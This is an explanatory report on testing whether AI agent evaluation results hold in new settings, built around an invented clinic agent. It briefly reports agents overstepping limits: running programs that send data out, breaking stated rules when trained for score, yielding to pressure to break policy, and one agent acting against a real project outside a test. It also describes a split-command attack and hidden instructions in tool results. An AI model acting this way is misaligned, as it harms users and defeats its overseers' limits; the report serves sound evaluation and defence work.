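To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The replay should have reproduced the real rates of misbehaviour, but for some kinds the rates were far off. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. Without such differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test environment therefore mattered more than changes in the mix of conversations, which reweighting addresses.

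The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed conversations. The classifier relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

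These figures measure how recognisable the transcripts were, not whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test while it was replying. Its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. The comparison also had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model would have to continue an older model's text, and the difference in style might hint that it is being tested.

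Replay can't measure rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a clinic would be able to measure only much more common failures. If the rural clinic replayed 20,000 messages, it would have a 14% chance of seeing no example of a failure that happens once in 10,000 messages, and a 67% chance of missing one that happens once in 50,000.

### When the agent uses tools

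Testing an agent by replaying past conversations is harder when the agent takes actions, because those actions depend on files, calendars and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Evaluators may not be able to rebuild all of them. If they let an unreleased agent use the live systems instead, the agent could cause the harm that the test was supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses and had read-only access to some network services. A separate model then tried to tell the real continuation of each session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one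 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with these simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This is good evidence that simulated tools can be realistic, but the test didn't forecast how a new model would behave. The comparisons between forecasts and rates after release come from ChatGPT, where the model could browse the web but didn't work through a company's files. The original session is also less useful for simulating tool responses when a new agent takes different actions.

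OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models this way is easier than predicting a model's rate of misbehaviour, because some of the simulation's errors affect both models.

A copy of the calendar would give the clinic agent a realistic booking tool for testing. Nurses are much harder to simulate realistically because the clinic doesn't know how they will respond to the agent's alerts.

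### Comparing the sources of evidence

The clinic could also run the agent alongside its staff without sending the agent's replies, as in Chou and colleagues' shadow evaluation. Or it could run a live trial with a small number of patients.

| Method | Main cost | Privacy problem | What still differs from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying real messages | Setting up the software once, then computing and grading | Reuses patients' stored messages | Patients can't respond to the new reply, and the messages may be out of date |
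| Simulating tools | Building and checking a simulator for each tool | May copy records as well as messages | The simulator may be wrong where the agent does something new |
| Running in parallel | Staff time to compare the agent's replies with their own | Sends current messages to the agent's supplier | Nobody acts on the agent's replies |
| Limited live trial | Close supervision, and possible harm to patients | Gives the agent access to live records | Few cases, and staff may be unusually careful |

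Protecting privacy can make replay less representative. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. It also left out business accounts and conversations with attachments. A clinic that replayed messages only from patients who agreed might miss those most worried about their privacy. Software that replaces every name with "[NAME]" could also give the model a new cue that it is being tested.

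Developers without access to private conversations can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

Parallel running has the advantage of using today's messages, but each test is realistic only until the agent acts differently from the staff. If the agent asks a follow-up question that the nurse didn't ask, it won't get an answer. The agent's tools also have to return something. The booking tool can report that bookings are switched off, which gives the agent a strong cue that this is a test, or it can report a booking that nobody made, which means the clinic is simulating the tool.

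Only a live trial can show how patients and nurses respond to the agent. AI companies already introduce new models gradually. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra models as coding agents before giving more of its staff access. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the public release also began with a limited set of organisations. The clinic could start with a few dozen patients and have a nurse approve every reply before the agent sends it. The agent's instructions should not mention the trial, since that would be another cue that it is being tested.

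A small trial can catch common problems but miss rare ones. If the agent handled 300 messages without disclosing another patient's details, the clinic could conclude with 95% confidence only that the disclosure rate was below about 1%. The clinic would also have to phase out the nurse's approval, because results with a nurse checking every reply don't show what happens without one.

The clinic can start by replaying stored messages, which puts no patient at risk from a bad reply, and use each method to predict the result of the next. If the agent sends alerts for 20% of messages in replay but 35% when it runs in parallel, staff should find out why before the agent replies to anyone. The messages patients send may have changed since the clinic stored the ones it replayed, or the agent may have behaved differently during replay.

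## How well agent results have held up in new settings

Researchers have measured how agents' results change with the task, tools, model, users, language or site, mostly by comparing one test with another. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an expert workshop, the organisers concluded that benchmarks cannot replace field tests and listed predicting real-world performance as an open research problem.

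### New tasks and benchmarks

People often choose between agents by their benchmark scores, assuming that the best agent on the benchmark will also be the best at the job. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that benchmark designers should test this assumption. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranking on one set of tasks and their ranking on another. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means the first doesn't help predict the second.

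The evidence comes from existing studies, not new experiments, and the results vary widely. In a comparison of agents across six benchmarks, correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In a 2025 competition on industrial maintenance, organisers ranked teams' agents on public tasks and again on hidden ones. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the work, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, but with so few teams the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.64 and 0.45.

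Even a high correlation would only help a clinic choose between agents, because the ranking would stay the same if every agent did 30 points worse in the new setting. Changes in a single agent's success rate are more informative, and Patel and colleagues cite two large ones from a benchmark for predicting machine faults. The pass rate was 84.1% on bearings but 42.7% on motors, although the scenarios had the same format. It also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were vaguer, as a machine operator's might be.

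Patel and colleagues would consider their concern unfounded if agents' rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks correlate at 0.85 or more in at least two of three planned tests. Most of their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and much of it is from unpublished student projects and technical reports. They have no data comparing agents' rankings with results at real plants.

Instructions that help an agent in one setting may not help in another. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) had a strong model write a short guide, or playbook, from records of an agent's runs. They then gave the unchanged guide to agents with other tasks, models or run-time limits.

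The guides transferred well on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. When models always chose their most likely next word, the guides raised success by up to 23.6 points. When word choice was slightly random, one guide started to hurt a small model's performance.

The results were much weaker on τ²-Bench, which covers customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The researchers tested 135 combinations of guide, model and type of service. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only one improvement remained clear, a gain of 9.7 points. On average, a guide worked 1.7 points better in the type of service it came from than in the other two. In one task the researchers chose as an illustration, a procedure for telecoms complaints led an airline agent to issue an unnecessary certificate, and the agent's success rate fell from 62% to 12%.

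The third test changed how much text the model could take in at once. Agents with a limit of 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) received a guide based on web research done with a limit of about 32,000. One agent averaged 24.7 tool calls with the guide and 10.4 without it, partly because it kept repeating the same searches. Across the agents tested with a changed limit, the guide did not reduce first-attempt success, but it lowered the chance of success within three attempts by 6 to 16 points. An evaluator who recorded only first-attempt success would have missed both this drop and the extra tool calls.

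### New tools and permissions

An attacker can split a harmful command into requests that look innocent separately. For example, the attacker can ask an agent in one message to write a function that returns a delete command, in another to write a function that returns a location, and in a third to run the two together. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, compared three defences against such attacks. They set them up using 55 tasks with file-system tools, then tested them on 295 tasks with eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites.

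ToolShield gives the agent written lessons from earlier experiments with its tools. MAGE uses a second model to track risks and check each action. ReDiR, the researchers' own method, turns the conversation so far into an internal signal that steers the model before it acts. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with the eight new kinds of tool.

| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
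|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ReDiR therefore worked well with tools that were new to it. ToolShield was at a disadvantage because it normally experiments with each new tool, which the researchers did not allow here. MAGE's protection varied between settings. For Gemma, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 58.6% to 10.0% with a database, but only from 83.3% to 76.7% on a shopping site. MAGE also refused part of 3 out of 10 harmless database tasks, although it had refused nothing in 20 harmless file-system tasks. A developer who tested MAGE only on files would not have found the weak protection on the shopping site or the refusals with the database.

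This comparison changed the tools but not the method of attack. Dai and colleagues also tested the defences against a new kind of attack on AgentDojo, where the attacker hides instructions in what a tool returns. ReDiR, the best defence with new tools, reduced successful attacks on Qwen only from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE reduced them to 1.2%, but the agent also completed less of its legitimate work (69.1%, down from 83.5%).

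Permissions can change even when the tools do not. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) created simulated office tasks in which an agent could score higher by breaking a stated rule, for example by making more requests to an outside service than it was allowed. Shen trained one copy of a small model to maximise the score, and another with a penalty for every run that broke a rule.

On tasks with limited permission, the original model finished without breaking a rule in 73% of attempts. Training for score alone reduced this to 25%, while training with the penalty raised it to 92%. When the same tasks gave more permission, the model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance within the rules in 94% of attempts, so it had learned to respond to the permission and not simply to make fewer requests.

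This behaviour carried over to new tasks with reworded permissions and to tasks with a separate limit for each account. It carried over less completely to tasks whose rules changed partway through. On 32 tasks where someone revised the evidence required for approval, the copy with the penalty completed 89.1% safely, compared with 53.1% for the copy without it. When the approval created new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%.

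These comparisons may overstate how much the penalty would help an ordinary model, because the other copy had learned to break rules from score-only training. Shen also built the training tasks and most of the test tasks by the same general method. The result is still encouraging for a clinic that changes what its agent may book. But an agent that breaks a rule in more than a third of cases after an approval changes its obligations would need software to enforce the new limits.

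### New model releases and configurations

An agent can return the right result and still cause harm while producing it. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document, and a choice of three programs with similar names. All three produced the correct output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data out. Agents could read the code before choosing. The study ran 7,549 trials with 20 model releases and 8 configurations (the software that connects a model to its tools).

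In the main comparison of 1,500 trials, agents ran the harmful program 167 times. It was first on the list in 162 of those cases, although it appeared equally often in each position. Agents that ran it had usually looked at only one program.

Newer releases often did better. Kimi K2.5 ran the harmful program in 22 of 75 trials, and its successor K3 never did. In another test, the researchers told agents to compare all three programs before choosing. MiniMax M2.5 still ran the harmful one in 17 of 18 trials, while the newer M3 did so in none.

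Seven model releases never ran the harmful program when they could choose a safe one. When the harmful program was the only one offered, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 25 and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25. The earlier result depended on having a safe alternative, so a company with only one approved program for a job could not rely on it.

The instruction to compare programs was a safeguard that transferred only partly. It reduced harmful choices from 69 to 14 out of 192 with two models across all eight configurations. On two new types of task, agents made 25 harmful choices out of 60 with this instruction and 26 when told to deliberate first instead.

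### Different users

Safety testers often use collections of harmful requests, which differ from what most people ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against real queries. A second method gave nearly the same figures.

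A model that gives no harmful replies to 520 independent test prompts probably has a harmful reply rate below 0.57% on prompts like those. This result puts no limit on the rate for other kinds of prompts, including any that real users send, unless the evaluator assumes some link between them and the test prompts.

Kaur's comparison has important limits. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the tests could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. By two other measures, the test collections differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries. The study also compared only the text of the prompts, not the models' replies.

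### Other languages

Most agent benchmarks are in English, and researchers usually translate them to test other languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven agents on a benchmark that was machine-translated into ten languages and partly checked by experts. With three attempts each, the agents had success rates 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in other languages than in English. The gap was concentrated in tasks that required coordinating several tools, and larger models did not close it.

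Some gaps of this kind come from the translation. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, adapted the related GAIA benchmark to five languages, checking that each translated question still matched its answer and made sense locally. This raised agents' success by up to 32.7% compared with lightly edited translations. The closest result was within 3.1% of the English one, but many other gaps remained large. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, reports that an earlier translation of τ-bench into five Southeast Asian languages had unnatural conversations and did not adapt local details. An agent that struggles with such conversations may do better with real customers.

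Success rates also miss some differences. *BabelArena* (2026) put 699 tasks into 23 languages and tested five models. In languages with fewer training resources, a larger share of the errors involved using tools or ordering steps. The agents also processed up to twice as much input as in English for the same tasks. A spending limit that is sufficient in English could therefore stop an agent before it finishes the same task in another language.

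*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of agents by national AI safety institutes and other government bodies in English and eight other languages, including French and Telugu. Participants from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere gave two agents 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. According to UK AISI, this was the third such exercise, after two in November 2024 and February 2025. The organisers mainly wanted to improve test methods, not to find out how the two models scored.

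The organisers' design helps distinguish changes in the agent from changes in the grader. People with native knowledge of each language labelled the runs, and the organisers counted how often two model graders disagreed with those labels. The developer of one grader officially supports it only in English. However, the labellers could consult the graders' verdicts, which may have made their labels agree with the graders more often.

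The definition of a pass also affects how to interpret differences between languages. An agent fails some harmless but risky tasks if it cannot operate the tools, so a lower pass rate in Telugu could mean that the agent was less capable in that language rather than less cautious. The institutes also used simulated tools to avoid real harm, and translating such a test changes only its language. The agent still has no local staff, records or habits to deal with.

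### Clinics in one Kenyan network

Penda Health, the Kenyan provider whose clinicians made fewer errors with an AI tool, has since taken part in a randomised trial of nearly the same tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 103 clinicians would have the tool and followed 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi.

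Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, so the earlier improvement in their work held up, but it didn't lead to a clear improvement in patients' health.

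The effect may have been similar across the clinics. The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, and a typical clinic's odds ratio differed from the average by a factor of about 1.25. But there were only 196 treatment failures, about 12 per clinic, so that factor could plausibly have been almost 2. The clinics also share an owner and a records system, so their results are weak evidence about a clinic in another country, or even one in Nairobi with a different owner.

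How clinicians used the advice also mattered, so the same tool could have a different effect at another provider whose staff respond differently. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious type of warning. The panel judged about 92% of the advice to be safe or mostly safe, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

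Penda's tool also changed over time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from the same 16 clinics in 2024. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases but included something harmful in 7.8%, and more than half of those harmful recommendations reached the final notes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how clinicians at that time pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, whereas in the trial the tool ran automatically. The trial's panel considered 4.2% of the advice it reviewed unsafe to some degree, but it reviewed only serious warnings, so comparing this figure with the earlier 7.8% doesn't show whether the tool became safer.

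### Whether a written domain would have predicted the results

The invented operating domain for the city clinic lists attributes such as language, tools, subject and software version. The table uses a similar list to classify the changes researchers tested.

| Change | Did the result hold? | Would the list have flagged the change? |
|---|---|---|
| File-system tools to eight other kinds | Yes for ReDiR, unevenly for MAGE | Yes, under tools |
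| Split-up attacks to hidden instructions | Mostly not for ReDiR | No |
| Fixed rules to rules that change during a run | Partly | Only if it covered who may authorise what |
| Bearings to motors | No | Yes, under subject |
| Clear requests to vague ones | No | No |
| A larger limit on text | No, the agent used far more tool calls | Yes, if version included settings |
| An older model release to a newer one | No, several improved greatly | Yes, under version |
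| Three programs to choose from, then only one | No | No |
| English to other languages | Partly, with some of the gap due to translation | Yes, under language |
| One Penda clinic to another | Apparently, but the estimate is imprecise | No, since the listed attributes stayed the same |

The list would have flagged most of the changes that are easy to see from outside, so it is useful for deciding when to test again. But it wouldn't have predicted their effects. New tools and a new machine both take an agent outside its written domain, yet ReDiR's protection survived a change of tools, while the maintenance agent's pass rate halved after a change of machine. A change of model version could make an agent much better or much worse.

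The changes that a written domain would have missed are more worrying, because nobody would have known to test the agent again. For example, a vague request is still in English, on the same subject and through the same channel, and an agent with only one program to choose from has the same tools as before. As Ryan and McDermid object, the conditions people think to write down may not be the ones that cause a system to fail.

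This comparison also benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows that vague requests caused failures can add vagueness to the list. In a fairer test, people would define the domain and predict which results would hold before seeing them, but none of these studies did that.

### Finding the reasons in logs

Evaluators can look for missing attributes in an agent's logs, which record what it received, did and produced at each step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators can't tell from a final score whether a result will carry over, because agents can reach the same score in different ways. For example, some coding agents have found the solution to a bug in a later version of the same project, which evaluators could see from the log but not from the score. A company with a new bug has no later version to copy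 from, so the agent's score would not apply there.

Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, used model graders to look for errors in the test, and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a "correct" answer that broke the airline's policy. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

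Most of that rise came from removing half the benchmark. The figures imply that agents solved only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks every time, so the average almost doubled without them. The search also began with tasks that agents failed, which made it more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The logs still record a reason for each exclusion, which other researchers can check.

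In 13 of the remaining tasks, the logs showed a simulated customer pressing the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although their overall scores were similar. GPT-4 Turbo might therefore perform much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at an airline whose customers are more insistent than the benchmark's. Kirgis and colleagues inferred this from simulated conversations and did not observe it at an airline.

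The city clinic could use its logs in the same way. Suppose that 40 of its 100 urgent test messages named a serious symptom and the other 60 only hinted at one. The agent handled 36 of the first group correctly (90%) and 24 of the second (40%). Its overall score of 60% doesn't show this difference. If four-fifths of the rural clinic's urgent messages only hint at the problem, the agent would handle about half of that clinic's urgent messages correctly. The city clinic could then add directness to its list of attributes, although someone would have to judge how direct each message is.

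Kirgis and colleagues answer two objections to this approach. The first is that designers should simply build better benchmarks, to which they reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that reading thousands of long logs requires model graders, which also make mistakes. They reply that noticing one specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and they recommend checking the graders' labels against human labels on logs not used to write the graders' instructions. That check is essential because graders have often passed runs in which an agent broke an airline's policy.

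A pattern in the logs may also have another cause, since messages that hint at a symptom might be longer or come from older patients. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. The clinic could run a small one by having nurses rewrite 50 of the hinting messages to name the symptom, changing nothing else. If the agent then handled many more of them correctly than before, the clinic would have good evidence that directness affects its performance.

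## Keeping an agent inside its operating domain

Test results for an operating domain apply only while the agent stays inside it. Developers can state the domain's limits in the agent's instructions or enforce them with software that runs outside the language model. Such software can reliably enforce limits on tools or working hours, but it is much less reliable at recognising a message that is urgent or unlike anything in the tests.

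### Stated limits and enforced limits

Suppose a clinic's agent may cancel only the appointments of the patient messaging it. If the limit is in the agent's instructions, the model reads it along with the patient's message and usually follows the limit. If the limit is in the booking tool, the tool checks the appointment against the patient's record and rejects any cancellation that doesn't match, regardless of the model's output.

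*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a limit written in an agent's instructions a "Pretty Please" request. It recommends enforcing concretely defined policies in code and using model-based checks for vaguer ones, such as a rule against flattering the user.

Stating an agent's limits explicitly helps keep it within them. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested models that decide whether a coding agent's action is within what the user authorised. Every model missed fewer out-of-scope actions when given an explicit statement of the scope. When agents carried out whole tasks with such statements, none proposed an out-of-scope command. However, the statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and nobody tried to trick the agents.

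Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing safety checks, which they call guards, outside the AI system. A check inside a language model relies on the same interpretation of the situation as the model's actions, so if the model misinterprets a message, the check may also miss the danger. They distinguish guards that engineers can verify from guards that depend on machine learning. Ordinary navigation software can keep an AI-controlled aircraft inside permitted airspace without information about the AI's goal. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which depends on machine learning and is much harder to verify. Enforcing the clinic's booking permissions is like enforcing the airspace limit, while enforcing its urgency limit is more like recognising pedestrians.

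Agents need enforced limits during testing too. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent acted against a real software project outside the test.

### Which rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues use the term "symbolic guardrail" for a fixed check in ordinary code. The table lists the six types they considered, with their airline examples and invented equivalents for the clinic.

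| Guardrail | Airline | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Validating a tool call | Check that the ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it | Check that the appointment belongs to the patient |
| Restricting the output format | Reject anything except a valid tool call or a message | The same |
| Fixing the order of actions | Block other tools until the customer has logged in | Block bookings until software has confirmed that the patient is registered |
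| Controlling information flow | Keep other passengers' details from the agent | Keep other patients' records from the agent |
| Requiring confirmation | A program asks the customer to confirm a cancellation | The patient presses a button to confirm |
| Using a fixed response | Show a standard summary after a cancellation | Show a standard emergency notice |

Hong and colleagues then reviewed the safety and security rules for three task-specific agents. They judged that software could enforce 42 of 51 rules for an airline agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, or 74% overall. Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. The medical assistant, the most similar to the clinic agent, had the lowest share of enforceable rules (60%). Its benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers used language models to write one, and a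 real hospital's rules might differ.

The rules that software could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, fixed procedures and common sense. Developers can sometimes substitute a cruder rule that software can enforce. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but it is hard to define in code what counts as asking. Software could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "some money back" would get nothing.

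The researchers also ran the agents with and without guardrails for the enforceable rules.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
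| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the guardrails, no run could break these rules, because the software rejected every call that would have broken them. The zero violation rate therefore follows from the design and doesn't cover the rules that software could not enforce.

Task success rose with guardrails in every comparison, although the airline gains could be due to chance. This matters because developers often fear that guardrails will stop agents from finishing their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a blocked call's error message which rule it broke, and then try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that fixed checks can raise task success. A wrong change to a database may make a task impossible to complete, so blocking the change keeps the task achievable.

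A fixed check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. In Hong and colleagues' version of the airline agent, the agent itself supplies the customer's ID to the cancellation tool. If it supplied the ticket owner's ID by mistake, the check could wrongly pass. *NOMOS* (2026) reduces this risk by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. The clinic could take the patient's identity directly from the portal login.

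The rule itself may also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a fixed rule with a missing exception will give the same wrong answer every time. If the clinic blocked all cancellations on the day of an appointment, it would also block one from a patient who had just gone into hospital.

The clinic's largest gap is still the reassuring but wrong reply, which changes no record. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model-based checker, examines only tool calls that change something, so it doesn't separately check what an agent reads or promises. The clinic could have a model check every reply, but this would be slower. *NOMOS* reports that its rebuilt version of PolicyGuard added 74% to the average length of a run, while its own fixed checks took microseconds.

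### Checking the plan, the setting and the execution

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, each with its own guarantee. In their example, a caregiver asks the care robot to bring water on its three visits if a resident needs it. The checks run in this order:

1. Before the robot observes its surroundings, software checks the plan against the request, the rules and the caregiver's authority. It would reject a plan that left out the water or sent the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
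2. Software then estimates the state of the building and checks that it is inside the operating domain.
3. While the robot moves, software monitors it continuously. It stops the robot if a resident steps into its path, and limits the force of its arm.

Each check passes its limits to the next, and the strictest limit applies. Later checks also report problems back to earlier ones. For example, if someone has moved the furniture in a room, the execution check reports the obstacle so that the earlier checks can change the plan.

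The domain check also sets the agent's level of autonomy (*L*), its permitted actions and tools (*Π*) and its time before a check-in (*H*). The clinic could use invented settings like these:

| Situation | Level | Tools | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month at a new clinic | Staff approve each reply | Calendar, draft replies, alerts | Every message |
| Daytime, with a nurse available | Agent replies by itself | Calendar, replies, alerts | Every four hours |
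| Evening, with no nurse | Agent only books appointments | Calendar, fixed notice | Every hour |
| Supplier has changed the model | Off | None | After new tests |

### How the guarantees combine

The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If they hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, they fail with probabilities 1 − *p*₁, 1 − *p*₂ and 1 − *p*₃. The chance that at least one fails can't be greater than the sum of these, so:

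P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) − (1 − *p*₃) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

In their appendix, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a lower bound of 0.77. The true probability would be this low if the failures never coincided, because 23 of every 100 runs (5 + 10 + 8) would have a failure. The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent.

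Someone who knows how often each guarantee holds after the earlier ones have held can use the chain rule to get an exact figure:

P(safe) = *p*₁ × *p*(2 given 1) × *p*(3 given 1 and 2) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

If the three guarantees were independent, the probability that all three hold would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787. The paper attributes the higher figure to filtering, since plans that pass the first check may cause fewer problems later. But if the domain guarantee holds in 90% of all runs and in 94% of runs with a good plan, it must hold in only 14% of runs with a bad plan. The plan and domain guarantees then fail together in 4.3% of runs. The system does better than 0.787 because more failures occur in the same runs, even though each guarantee fails as often as it would if the three were independent.

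Another calculation in the appendix assumes that each pair of guarantees fails together in only 2% of runs, and gives 0.826 for the same system. The appendix also presents 0.830 as a lower bound, but it is higher than 0.826 and is actually an upper bound, because its formula ignores runs where all three guarantees fail. These errors don't affect the 0.77 bound.

Strengthening two checks can't make up for a weak third one. If the domain guarantee held only 75% of the time, the lower bound would fall to 0.62. Raising the other two probabilities to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.73.

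### Whether three layers are the minimum

Bensalem and colleagues argue that every system needs at least three layers because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. Software can compare a plan with the rules before the robot senses anything, but it can't check the building until it has sensor data, or check for collisions until the robot moves. If designers merged two of the checks, one would run either before its information was available or after the robot had begun to act.

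The proof requires software to approve the plan before observing the world, because physical actions are usually irreversible. But a software agent can often observe without changing anything. The clinic agent could read the calendar, and one program could then check the patient's identity, the clinic's rules and the nurse's hours together before the agent booked anything. The agent would need an earlier check only for information it might not be allowed to read.

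Bensalem and colleagues reply that a program like this still contains separate stages, hidden inside a single component. This makes their claim hard to disprove, since they can count any successful two-layer design as a three-layer one. Their stronger argument is the practical one that auditors can test each check separately if designers keep the checks apart.

An agent that works one step at a time without a full plan, like the clinic's, also needs more frequent checks. Software would have to check every tool call.

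The third layer's meaning is less clear for an agent that only uses software, since it has no arm or wheels to control. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents that help run networks and computer systems, where engineers already use similar controls. For example, if an update slows down a service, an agent might propose a fix. Software first applies the fix to a small part of the system and reverses it if problems appear. The agent also has a limited budget for its actions. The review found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes themselves.

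At the clinic, software could confirm that each booking appears in the calendar, stop the agent after ten cancellations in an hour, and track whether a nurse opens each alert. But the agent sends a reply to a patient in a single step, so any check on the reply has to happen before then.

### Detecting messages outside the domain

In the invented rural clinic, 15% of messages describe five symptoms, which the city's tests never covered. Without a detector, the agent's overall success rate could be from 0.68 to 0.83, so it may fall below the 0.75 the clinic requires.

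Suppose a detector sends 90% of the five-symptom messages to staff and has no false alarms. Of every 1,000 messages, 850 are of a tested type, and the agent handles 680 of these correctly. The detector diverts 135 of the 150 five-symptom messages and misses 15. The agent therefore accepts 865 messages, or 86.5%, and its success rate on them has these limits:

- Lowest: 680 ÷ 865 = 0.786
- Highest: (680 + 15) ÷ 865 = 0.803

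Even allowing for sampling error in the original tests, the lower limit is about 0.753, so the agent passes. The table shows results for other detectors, ignoring sampling error. The last column assumes that staff handle 70% of diverted messages correctly.

| Untested messages diverted | False alarms among tested types | Messages the agent accepts | Agent's success rate | Whole clinic's success rate |
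|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0.680 to 0.830 | 0.680 to 0.830 |
| 50% | None | 92.5% | 0.735 to 0.816 | 0.733 to 0.808 |
| 90% | None | 86.5% | 0.786 to 0.803 | 0.775 to 0.790 |
| 90% | 10% | 78% | 0.785 to 0.804 | 0.766 to 0.781 |
| 90% | 30% | 61% | 0.780 to 0.805 | 0.749 to 0.764 |

The range of possible rates for the agent widens when the detector misses cases. The detector has to catch at least 62% of the five-symptom messages for the lowest possible rate to reach 0.75.

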